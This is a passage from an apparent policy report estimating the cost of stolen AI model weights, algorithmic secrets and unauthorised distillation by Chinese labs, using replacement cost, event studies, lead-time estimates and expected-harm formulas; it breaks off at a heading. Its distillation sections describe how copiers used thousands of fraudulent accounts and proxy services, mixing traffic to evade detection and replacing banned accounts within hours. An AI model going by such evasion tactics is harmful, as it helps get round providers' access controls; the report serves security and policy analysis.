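Banerjee doubts that stolen weights have much financial value, but guesses that some states might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model. He expects interest only from countries competing to build the most advanced AI. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the $100 million, so it can't serve as a market price. The model in the worked case cost ten times that amount to train.

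The fall in a lab's share price after a theft could indirectly indicate what the stolen material was worth. Hindustan Times cites reports that Anthropic would be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion when it listed its shares. If news of a theft reduced the value of a company that size by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion to $20 billion, more than the cost of even a $10 billion training run. But the fall would also reflect fears of lawsuits, new regulation and lost contracts, and it would measure the loss to shareholders rather than to the country.

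A developer's security spending can also indicate how much it thinks its weights are worth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training a new model to improve its protections against weight theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a delay cost $200 million and cut the annual probability of theft from 5% to 3%. If the company expected the benefit to last only one year, the delay would make financial sense only if a theft would cost it at least $10 billion, since 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. The company may have had other reasons for the delay, such as its public safety commitments, in which case this calculation would overstate what it thought the weights were worth.

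### Why secrets are harder to price

Algorithmic secrets also help a thief with future models, an advantage that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "generative". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published could have made every later language model more useful, even though the theft would not have given them a model.

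Suppose a stolen method halves the computing power needed for training, and the thief plans three models that would otherwise cost $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion to train. The secret would save $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, or $3.5 billion in total. The weights in the worked case would save at most $1 billion, counting only the final training run. But if other labs publish the method after the first of the three models, the secret is worth only $500 million. It is worth nothing to a thief who lacks the chips to train anything and can't sell it.

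The value of a stolen method depends on the thief's plans and on how long the method stays secret and useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. A secret can lose its value if a better method replaces it or another lab discovers it independently. Outsiders can easily notice some ideas, such as reasoning models, from how a product behaves, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

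Neither the cost of developing a research secret nor its size is a good guide to its value. A lab may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on experiments and learn only that an approach fails, or it may find something valuable in an afternoon. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism, the central idea in the transformer, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

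A record of failed experiments could be worth as much as a successful method. Anthropic's training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in six months. A rival with a research budget of that size could save almost $600 million over the same period if stolen notes let it skip a tenth of the work. But the developer that lost the notes would probably not have priced them separately.

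Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the effect of stealing any particular secret. They let each organisation decide which secrets are sensitive enough to protect. That is reasonable for security planning, which may need only a ranking, but it does not provide the loss figure needed for an expected-loss calculation.

### The excludability ratio

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a technical measure that could help when a thief gets only part of what is needed. They study a system in which many strangers train a model together over a network and each holds only some of the weights. The organisers want to stop any participant from assembling a complete copy, since they could not charge for a model that participants already had. The researchers define:

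Excludability ratio = computing power to produce an equally good model from what the attacker obtained ÷ computing power to train the original

The numerator includes the computing power the attacker contributes while taking part. A ratio near 0 means the attacker has almost everything needed, and a ratio near 1 means the stolen material saves almost no computing power. In the researchers' system, the weights change regularly so that pieces collected at different times do not fit together. An attacker who tried to repair the mismatched pieces by further training needed at least 60% of the data required to train from scratch, which suggests a ratio of 0.6 or more. The researchers demonstrated the system on models of around a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

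The ratio would be close to 0 for a lab's full set of weights, so the thief in the worked case would save nearly the whole $1 billion. With fragments that have a ratio of 0.6, the thief would save $400 million. A secret that halves the cost of training would have a ratio of 0.5 for each model the thief built with it. An analyst could use the ratio to compare these thefts, but would first need to know exactly what the thief took and test how much it helped.

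The ratio leaves out data, salaries and earlier experiments. A thief who took only a dataset would still need to do the whole training run, so the ratio would be about 1 even if the dataset had cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

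## What dollar figures have governments put on technology theft, and how were they made?

American officials quoted national totals for stolen technology long before AI labs became a concern. The best-known totals run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They start from the whole economy, which avoids pricing any particular model or secret. The estimate most relevant to AI labs is from 2026 and concerns distillation.

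### The $600 billion figure

The most quoted number comes from a research institute, the National Bureau of Asian Research, rather than a government. In a 2017 update to its first report, the institute's Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property (the IP Commission) estimated that counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets cost the US economy more than $225 billion a year, and perhaps as much as $600 billion.

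Trade secrets account for most of both figures. The Commission put them at $180 billion to $540 billion, counterfeit goods at $29 billion to $41 billion, and pirated software at $18 billion. The US economy then produced a little over $18 trillion a year, so the trade-secret range is almost exactly 1% to 3% of that. This suggests that the Commission applied a percentage to national income rather than adding up known thefts. If so, the estimate would rise with the economy regardless of how much was stolen.

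Officials soon dropped the lower figure. In August 2017, the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, wrote that intellectual-property theft cost American businesses as much as $600 billion a year, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *American Genius is under Attack from China* (2017). He put most of the blame on China, saying it accounted for 87% of the counterfeit goods seized at the border. But counterfeits make up at most $41 billion, or about 7%, of the Commission's $600 billion total, and China's share of border seizures doesn't measure its share of trade-secret theft.

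In comments on proposed tariffs, the IP Commission (2018) wrote that the annual loss "likely reaches $600 billion", which had been the upper limit of its estimate a year earlier. It argued that the loss probably exceeded the American trade deficit in goods with China, which was $375 billion in 2017. That is true near the top of the earlier range, but at the bottom, $225 billion, the loss would have been $150 billion smaller than the deficit.

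This range is too wide to show the effect of a single theft. Its ends are $375 billion apart, while the training run in the worked case cost $1 billion. Analysts also can't divide the total by the number of thefts to get an average loss, because nobody knows how many thefts there were.

### The White House estimate of 2018

*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, put that cost at $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, or 0.31% to 0.58% of GDP, as PropertyCasualty360 (2018) reported. The estimate's scope differs from the IP Commission's. It includes denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or network offline, as well as data breaches and stolen secrets, according to *Cyberattacks are costly, and things could get worse* (2018), an AFP story. It leaves out theft by an employee who walks off with documents.

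The Council relied mostly on what happened to companies' share prices after cyber incidents, according to SecureWorld (2018), which drew on a report by the news site NextGov. Economists call this kind of analysis an event study. They work out how a company's shares would have moved on an ordinary day, subtract that from the actual movement and multiply the difference by the company's market value:

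Estimated loss = (expected return − actual return) × market value

Suppose a company worth $50 billion discloses a breach, and its shares fall 2% on a day when similar shares rise 0.5%. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, so investors have marked the company down by $1.25 billion relative to similar companies. This method is useful because it needs no access to the victim's records and includes the future losses that investors expect.

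The result depends on how long the economist tracks the share price. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow finds that small attacks cause only brief dips, while major ones can depress a share price for much longer. A one-day measurement could therefore overstate the cost of a small attack and understate that of a large one.

The breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, shows how far shareholders' losses can differ from the country's. Surnow's figures for it total about $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion. Of this, $575 million to $700 million was for legal settlements, and any of that money Equifax paid to other Americans was a loss to its shareholders but stayed in the country. At least another $1 billion was for security improvements that a court ordered, which presumably had some value.

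The Council warned that cyberattacks also harm people outside the company attacked. Investors have no reason to mark down the company's shares for damage that falls on others, so economists have to estimate that damage separately.

In the worked case, the developer does not know about the theft for three months, so its share price can't react and the method gives a loss of zero. The measured loss stays at zero if the developer then discovers the theft and keeps quiet, even though a foreign service has the model. If the developer announces the theft, the loss appears all at once, three months late.

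The Council warned that its total was probably "only a small fraction" of what a large-scale conflict in cyberspace would cost, as quoted by SecureWorld. A state's theft of a frontier model isn't a conflict of that kind, but it has more in common with such rare, serious events than with the average data breach.

### Estimates that do not fit together

The IP Commission's lowest figure for trade secret theft alone, $180 billion, is well above the Council's highest figure for all malicious cyber activity. Both could be right if most stolen secrets leave through employees, business partners and other routes that don't involve hacking. But in 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence put the annual cost of economic espionage by hacking at $400 billion, nearly four times the Council's upper limit for the following year. Theft without hacking can't explain that gap, because the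 Council's estimate included economic espionage by hacking along with other malicious cyber activity.

The two offices probably measured different things, perhaps the value of what was taken in one case and the damage to the companies in the other, since victims' losses from hacking are unlikely to have fallen that much in a year. Adding the three estimates together would count some losses more than once, because all three cover trade secrets stolen by hackers.

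Surnow calls the costs of cyberattacks "difficult to estimate" and thinks the business costs companies report are probably too low. That judgement is fair, but it applies only to incidents that companies noticed and disclosed.

### Billions of dollars a year from distillation

US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley labs "billions of dollars in ...", according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). The article is a reprint of a Bloomberg story that first appeared on 6 April 2026 as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

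The "billions" figure comes from one person, who described the officials' findings on condition of anonymity. The story does not give a more precise figure or identify the officials' agency, the year they looked at or their method. No official version seems to have appeared since.

Because the estimate counts profit, it covers only private loss and leaves out any military or intelligence advantage that China gained. "Profit" here must mean forgone profit, since Anthropic, for one, was still making an operating loss.

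Even then, "profit" is ambiguous. Suppose the officials meant $3 billion. At Anthropic's margin of 66 cents on the dollar, before research and other overheads, the labs would have had to lose about $4.5 billion in sales as customers went elsewhere. At its adjusted operating margin of 11%, the lost sales would have had to be about $27 billion.

The story also does not say that all the copying was Chinese. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). If the officials included copying between American companies, other American companies gained part of what the labs lost.

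### What the labs and agencies have counted

There is much firmer information about the number of requests.

| Disclosure | Accused | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million outputs from Claude, through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts |
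| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Those four companies, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with several American companies' models |

Sokhansanj's counts for the companies in the February disclosure range from 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to 3.4 million for Moonshot and about 13 million for MiniMax. The June figure comes from a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress and covers 22 April to 5 June, according to Hindustan Times' *How China is threatening US national security through AI theft*. That is an average of 640,000 outputs a day, or about 26 from each account, so no single account would have needed to look especially busy.

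Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a proxy service, a middleman that resells access, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

In their joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI go further than the companies' disclosures by calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

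But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's contribution to China's AI sector as a whole.

### Why a number of queries is not a loss

An analyst could try to price the outputs at what a legitimate customer would have paid. If the 28.8 million outputs in the June letter averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 28.8 billion tokens, about seven times the number Epoch AI reports was enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. At a deliberately high price of 50 cents per 1,000 tokens, they would cost $14.4 million. A full year at the same pace would cost about $117 million.

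That is far short of billions, and the account holders may have paid for some of it. So if the officials' estimate is roughly right, most of the loss must come from sales that American companies later lost to the copied models, and query counts don't measure those sales.

The counts are also a doubtful measure of how much was copied, because some requests had another purpose. Just Security explains that the proxy services mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests to make the distillation harder to spot. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks the idea that all the grey-market accounts serve distillation is "likely overblown", according to Thorbecke's *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*. Students and professors in China use such accounts to get access to good models. NSA, CISA and FBI themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming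 tool, for its ordinary software work. That use would be unauthorised, but it doesn't involve training on the model's answers.

The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, reports that distilling open models is widely accepted. OpenAI is very unlikely to have lost sales because Moonshot distilled this model.

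Copiers can also buy conversations with a model from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as elusive and harder to stop than direct attacks. The lab would have no queries from the copier to count, because it would see only its normal customers using the model in the normal way.

Exchanges also vary in value. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A short grade on a well-chosen problem might be worth more than pages of ordinary text. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that a stronger model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what a weaker model has already learned, and don't always improve the weaker model.

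### Would the copier's customers have paid the American price?

To get from copying to lost profit, an analyst has to make several assumptions about the copier's customers. One way to set them out is:

Lost profit = V × s × g × m

Here V is what the copier's sales would have been worth at American prices, s is the share of that business that would otherwise have gone to American labs, g is the share of it that the copier won because of distillation, and m is the labs' profit on each extra dollar of sales.

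Price strongly affects s. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, says use of open-weight models surged because the flagship models are "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the price. A company that pays $10,000 a year for such a model would not necessarily pay $500,000 for an American one. It might use AI less or choose another cheap model.

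Suppose a Chinese company sells $100 million of access at a fiftieth of the American price. At the American price, that access would sell for $5 billion (V). If every customer would have paid that price, and the company owed all its sales to distillation, American labs would lose $3.3 billion in profit at a 66% margin. If only a tenth of the business would have gone to American labs, and distillation explained 30% of it, the loss would be $99 million, or 3% of the first estimate. All the inputs except the price gap and the margin are invented, but none is absurd.

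For sales within China, s may be close to zero, because a lab can't easily claim to have lost customers it refuses to serve. Anthropic's terms prohibit Chinese companies from using Claude, and other American developers have similar rules, as Hindustan Times notes.

The formula leaves out the profit American labs might lose by cutting prices to keep their customers. A 5% cut on $20 billion of sales would cost them $1 billion in profit even if no customer left. But many of those customers are American, so much of the money would stay in the country. The same is true of the money American start-ups save by using Chinese models. Thorbecke argues that American developers would suffer most if either government restricted such models. An estimate of the national economic loss would have to subtract these savings, but the officials' figure, as Bloomberg reported it, covers only the labs' losses.

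Labs may also make their products worse to protect them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably began hiding its Gemini models' reasoning, which outside researchers had been using in their work, because it feared distillation. Neither the query counts nor a tally of lost sales would include this harm.

### How much of the gain came from distillation?

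The value of g is the most disputed. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the companies in the February disclosure, although its models are among China's most powerful. If each exchange had produced 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 150 million tokens from Claude, less than 4% of the amount that was enough to distil R1. This comparison is a good reason not to rank the companies' gains by the size of their campaigns, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek gained little. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's models too.

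Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, is among those who think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances, according to Hindustan Times. His view deserves some weight because his employer has complained to Congress about distillation and would gain from a larger estimate. His view is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, but both could be true if the companies depend on distillation to keep up and make most of their improvements in other ways.

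A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, and compare the results. Only the copier has everything needed to run this test on its own model. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the improvement from any one campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside". Sokhansanj proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study the question, including whether open models already on the market would have given the copiers the same help.

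Investors' reactions can't settle the question either. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told Fortune (2026) that the news about Alibaba could help Anthropic's listing by making the company look strategically important, or hurt it by making future profits look less safe. He expected the second effect to be stronger. An event study would measure only the net effect.

### How China and the accused companies have responded

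The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the accusations unfounded and an attempt to undermine China's AI industry. Martindale reports that China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Alibaba reportedly banned its employees from using Claude after Anthropic's letter became public, but the ban is not evidence for or against the figure of 28.8 million outputs.

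The Chinese government's role remains unclear. Anthropic said in February that it had no evidence of direct coordination by Beijing, according to Fox News. NSA, CISA and FBI later wrote that the government "likely" knew about the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them. This matters for a national-security estimate because commercial copying and state espionage cause different losses. Just Security argues that the distinction may not last, because China's armed forces have already bought systems built on DeepSeek's models.

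Another objection is that American labs did much the same thing. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media companies are suing those labs for training on their work. This affects whether distillation belongs in a total for theft, though it does not reduce the labs' losses. Sokhansanj argues that copyright does not protect a model's outputs, and that a trade-secret claim would probably fail because any customer can see them. In his view, the clearest offence is the use of false accounts to get round a ban. A total limited to stolen intellectual property might therefore exclude distillation.

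### Is a rough figure good enough to set penalties?

Supporters of penalties can reply that the government does not need a precise loss figure. Just Security describes a copier's position as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost", and IAPS makes a similar argument. If copiers risk almost nothing, even a penalty based on a rough estimate would be an improvement.

Setting a penalty for copying requires an estimate of the copier's gain. To deter a copier that cares only about money, the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed the gain. If a company gains $500 million from distillation and has a 25% chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed $2 billion. If it gains $50 million, the penalty must exceed $200 million, so a tenfold error in the estimated gain produces a tenfold error in the penalty.

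The reported estimate also measures the wrong quantity for deterrence, which depends on what the copier gained. The officials estimated what American labs lost, which can be a very different amount. For example, a Chinese developer that releases a distilled model for free may take customers from American labs and earn very little itself.

Just Security and IAPS both recommend, as the main penalty, adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. This does not require a dollar figure. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is acting against American security or foreign-policy interests. Evidence of thousands of fraudulent accounts is more useful for that than an estimate of lost profit.

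## How much lead time would a rival gain?

Analysts can also express a rival's gain in months. Lead time is how long a rival takes to reach a capability that the leader already has, and a theft shortens it:

Lead time gained = date the rival would have reached the capability without the theft − date it reaches it with the theft

If a country would have built an equal model in December but can use a stolen copy from August, it has gained four months.

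Strategists often measure a lead in months rather than dollars because who gets a capability first can matter more than what it cost. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives an example. Firefox's developers had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. In one month they fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. *2028* argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The model might have cost the same to train in either case, so its dollar cost might not reflect this difference.

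Nobody can observe when the rival would have matched the stolen model without the theft, so the analyst has to assume a date. The date depends on assumptions about how fast the rival's own labs would have progressed, whether they could have distilled the model after its release, and whether anyone would have published an equal model with open weights.

The lead time a rival gains from one theft also depends on whether it would have stolen the same model anyway. A forum post, *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, predicts that if very powerful AI arrives soon, China will probably steal the key American models because the labs' security will be too weak. If a second spy would have copied the same file a month later, the first theft gained China only one month. An analyst who assessed the two thefts separately could find each almost harmless, even though together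 they gave away the whole lead.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates start from the current gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply its scores rise with ability, then gives each AI model the ability score that best predicts its results, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

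Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and counting back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At a rounded 15 points a year, a six-month lead equals 7.5 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in some scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, but Epoch AI gives a range of 139.8 to 153.2, equivalent to almost 11 months of progress.

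Several newer estimates are available. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that Moonshot had just announced.

| Source | Chinese or open model | What it was tested on | Months behind |
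|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's choice of benchmarks | About 8 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | About 2 |
| UK AISI, quoted by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Capabilities Index, own calculation | 4.4 to 5.3 |
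| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated lag most. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA, a science test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is more credible than the two months implied by DeepSeek's own results. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, and a developer can't easily train for tests it has never seen.

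Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, but scaling01 notes that none of them covers cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. CAISI based its preliminary score for the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding, the kind used to build web pages, but that result is weak evidence of how far behind China is in the abilities that would most worry a security agency.

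A percentage lead on a test doesn't show how many months behind a rival is. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). A rival might need a week or a year to make up 2.7%, depending on how fast scores on that test are rising.

Even on one index, the gap in points can imply a different lag from the gap in months. The open models in Epoch AI's 2026 comparison were eight points behind on average. At 14 points a year, that would be almost seven months, but their lag in months was four. One likely reason is that progress comes in jumps. When an American lab releases a much better model, the gap in points widens the same day, but the gap in months only starts to grow that day.

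Measuring the lead by release dates also misses part of it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. In July, the blogger scaling01 presumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished training their next models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, but had not yet released them. scaling01 also thinks that American labs' more thorough safety testing could add a month to the true gap. Chinese labs may hold back models too, so an analyst can't simply add these delays to the published figures.

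All the figures in the table are backward-looking. They show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A theft saves the rival the time it would have needed to match the leader's present model, which has to be forecast. The two figures are equal if both countries progress at the same steady rate, but the forecast is longer if the leader speeds up. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Eleven months is more than twice Kimi K3's backward-looking gap. The six months in the worked case correspond to the forecast, because they are the time the thief's country would have needed to catch up.

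### How many months is copying worth?

Anthropic says the American lead is currently "at least several months". It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its chip export controls and stopped distillation. These figures don't show how much time distillation alone gains a rival, because tighter chip controls would provide part of the longer lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in both policies, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

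An unnamed source close to Anthropic said China was six to nine months behind and would be more than 18 months behind without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, which took the remarks from the New York Post. This implies that distillation has gained China at least nine to 12 months.

The claimed effect is very large, and its only support is a second-hand remark by someone close to a company with a stake in the matter. Between 2023 and 2025, the largest gap Epoch AI measured was 14 months, and that peak came before the distillation campaigns that American agencies date from late 2024. The source is therefore claiming that without distillation, Chinese labs would now be further behind than at any time in that period. This is possible if the chip shortage has worsened, but the claim needs more evidence than the source gave.

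The source's figures imply that distillation removes at least half of the gap that would otherwise exist. This also conflicts with Toner (2026). *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* says distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese labs keep up. Helen Toner runs a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She gives no figure in months and says the public evidence does not show how much distillation contributes. She has less commercial reason than Anthropic to favour a high estimate, so her doubts deserve at least as much weight as the source's numbers.

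Toner also explains why an estimate for distillation can't be used for a theft of weights. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but it doesn't produce a complete copy of the model, as stealing the weights does.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". It argues, among other things, that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep paying for something that didn't work. That is persuasive evidence of some gain, but not of its size, because a company might pay to gain three weeks as readily as a year.

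CNAS also explains why the benchmark scores can't settle the matter. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. The labs could have produced this pattern by copying the skills that are easiest to extract, or by spending their limited computing power on the most useful skills. Jared Dunnmon, a former Pentagon AI official, likewise told the New York Post that it was hard to separate copying from genuine research. CNAS wants the government to act before it has complete information, so its case doesn't depend on an exact figure.

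Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write in a RAND paper that a theft of algorithmic secrets "could compress years of AI progress". This is part of their argument for protecting secrets, not the result of a calculation.

The researchers' figures allow a rough check. At the eight-month halving time given earlier, a stolen method that halves the computing power needed for a given performance is worth eight months of algorithmic progress. But labs also use about five times more computing power for training each year. Together, the two trends increase effective computing power about fifteenfold a year, so the same method is worth only about three months of overall progress. To save two years of algorithmic progress, stolen secrets would have to cut the computing power needed by a factor of nine. A thief who copied a lab's entire code repository might manage that, but one overheard idea probably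 wouldn't be enough.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, China's theft of weights has a much larger effect because models already speed up AI research by then, so the stolen copy helps Chinese researchers build the next model. The scenario is meant to warn of how fast AI might develop, and its writers chose the rates of progress themselves. It shows how a gain could grow after a theft, but it isn't evidence for a particular number of months.

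### The worked case in months

Suppose the thief needs two months to get the stolen model working on its own chips and software. Its country would have built an equal model six months after the theft, so the theft gains it at most four months. If the developer discovers the theft after three months, the thief has already been using the model for one month, and even an immediate response could affect only the remaining three.

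Four months is the most time the theft could have saved, because the thief's country might have caught up sooner by other means. If the developer had released the model after a month and the country's own labs had distilled an equally useful model from it by the fifth month, the theft would have saved the country only three months.

Other assumptions change the result more:

| Change to the worked case | Lead time gained |
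|---|---|
| None | 4 months at most |
| The thief takes only secrets and needs three months to train a model with them | 3 months at most |
| A shortage of chips delays use of the model until the fifth month | 1 month |
| The thief's country would have needed 11 months to catch up | 9 months |
| The insider goes on copying each new model | 4 months on every model |
| The stolen model speeds up the thief's research by two-thirds | 4 months on this model, about 2.7 on later ones |

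The three-month training time comes from Epoch AI, which uses it to illustrate why an imitator that copies a lab's methods still lags behind. The row for secrets covers only the first model trained with them.

With continued access, the thief would stay two months behind the developer instead of six. The gain on each model is the same as in the basic case, but it continues for as long as the insider has access. An analyst who reports a gain of "four months" should therefore state whether it is a single head start or a lasting reduction in the developer's lead.

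A shortage of chips limits how much the thief can do with its four months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If a research project needs 100,000 chip-days, a developer with 10,000 spare chips would finish it in ten days, while a thief with 1,000 would need 100 days, most of the time it gained. As with running costs, the shortage matters much less for a small hacking operation than for a large research programme.

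If the US and China have the same model, the difference between them comes mainly from how many copies each can run. *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* therefore recommends that export controls cover chips suited to running models as well as those used to train them.

A stolen model that speeds up research can leave a gain that outlasts the model itself:

Extra months gained = months of use × (research speed with the model ÷ normal speed − 1)

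With Banerjee's hypothetical fivefold speed-up, four months of use would produce 20 months' worth of research, a gain of 16 months. But models can't speed up the part of the work that depends on scarce chips. If half the research time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and the model makes only the other half five times faster, research as a whole goes about 1.67 times as fast, and the gain falls to about 2.7 months.

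The thief's country would then be 2.7 months ahead of where it would have been without the theft, but it might still fall further behind the United States, because American labs can use the same model in their own research and have more chips to run it on. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the speed-up from using AI in research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected that to change within a few years, possibly widening the gap.

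### Does a gain of four months matter?

A shorter lead harms a country only if a rival uses the time it gains. If the thief spends four months testing the model and never uses it in an operation, the United States has lost part of its lead but suffered no other damage. RAND argues in a commentary that a narrow gap on benchmarks is not "strategically decisive" and that what counts is how widely a country can use AI across its economy. RAND also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, that forecast was wrong, since no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was released in April, by the end of the year. But the argument about wider use doesn't depend on the forecast.

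Anthropic agrees that a country with slightly weaker models could gain the advantage by adopting them faster. But it argues that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". If that is right, four months would be plenty of time to use a stolen model for hacking. Reorganising an army around it would probably take longer.

The gain from a single theft may also disappear within one generation of models. In the basic worked case it lasts six months, until the country's own labs produce an equal model. If both sides have kept up their pace, the country is then six months behind the developer again. Some of the gain may last longer if the thief has used the stolen model to produce training data. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from the Chinese model.

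There is also no accepted rate for converting months of lead time into dollars or military advantage. One could derive a dollar rate from replacement cost, but it would measure only what a developer saves by waiting. At the threefold yearly fall in training costs used earlier, an equal model would cost $833 million to train two months after the theft and $577 million after six. Having the model four months earlier would then be worth roughly $255 million, or $64 million a month. That rate would be the same whether the thief used the model to break into power grids during those months or didn't use it at all.

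## What harm could follow from a stolen model or a sabotaged lab?

A country that gains four months with a stolen model has four months in which to use it against someone. Analysts can try to put a price on that use. They list the attacks that the model would make more likely, estimate how much more likely each one becomes, and multiply by its cost in lives and property:

Expected harm = Σ (probability of attack i with the theft − probability without it) × cost of attack i

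The harm from a theft is the expected damage it adds, because hackers and weapons programmes exist without the stolen model. To use invented numbers, suppose the thief's country has a 4% chance of carrying out a major cyberattack on American hospitals and power companies in the next year, and the stolen model raises this to 6%. If the attack would cost $5 billion in damage and lost output, the theft adds 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, in expected harm. If the model also made the attack more destructive, so that it cost $8 billion, the added harm would be 6% of $8 billion minus 4% of $5 billion, or $280 million.

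### Putting lives into money

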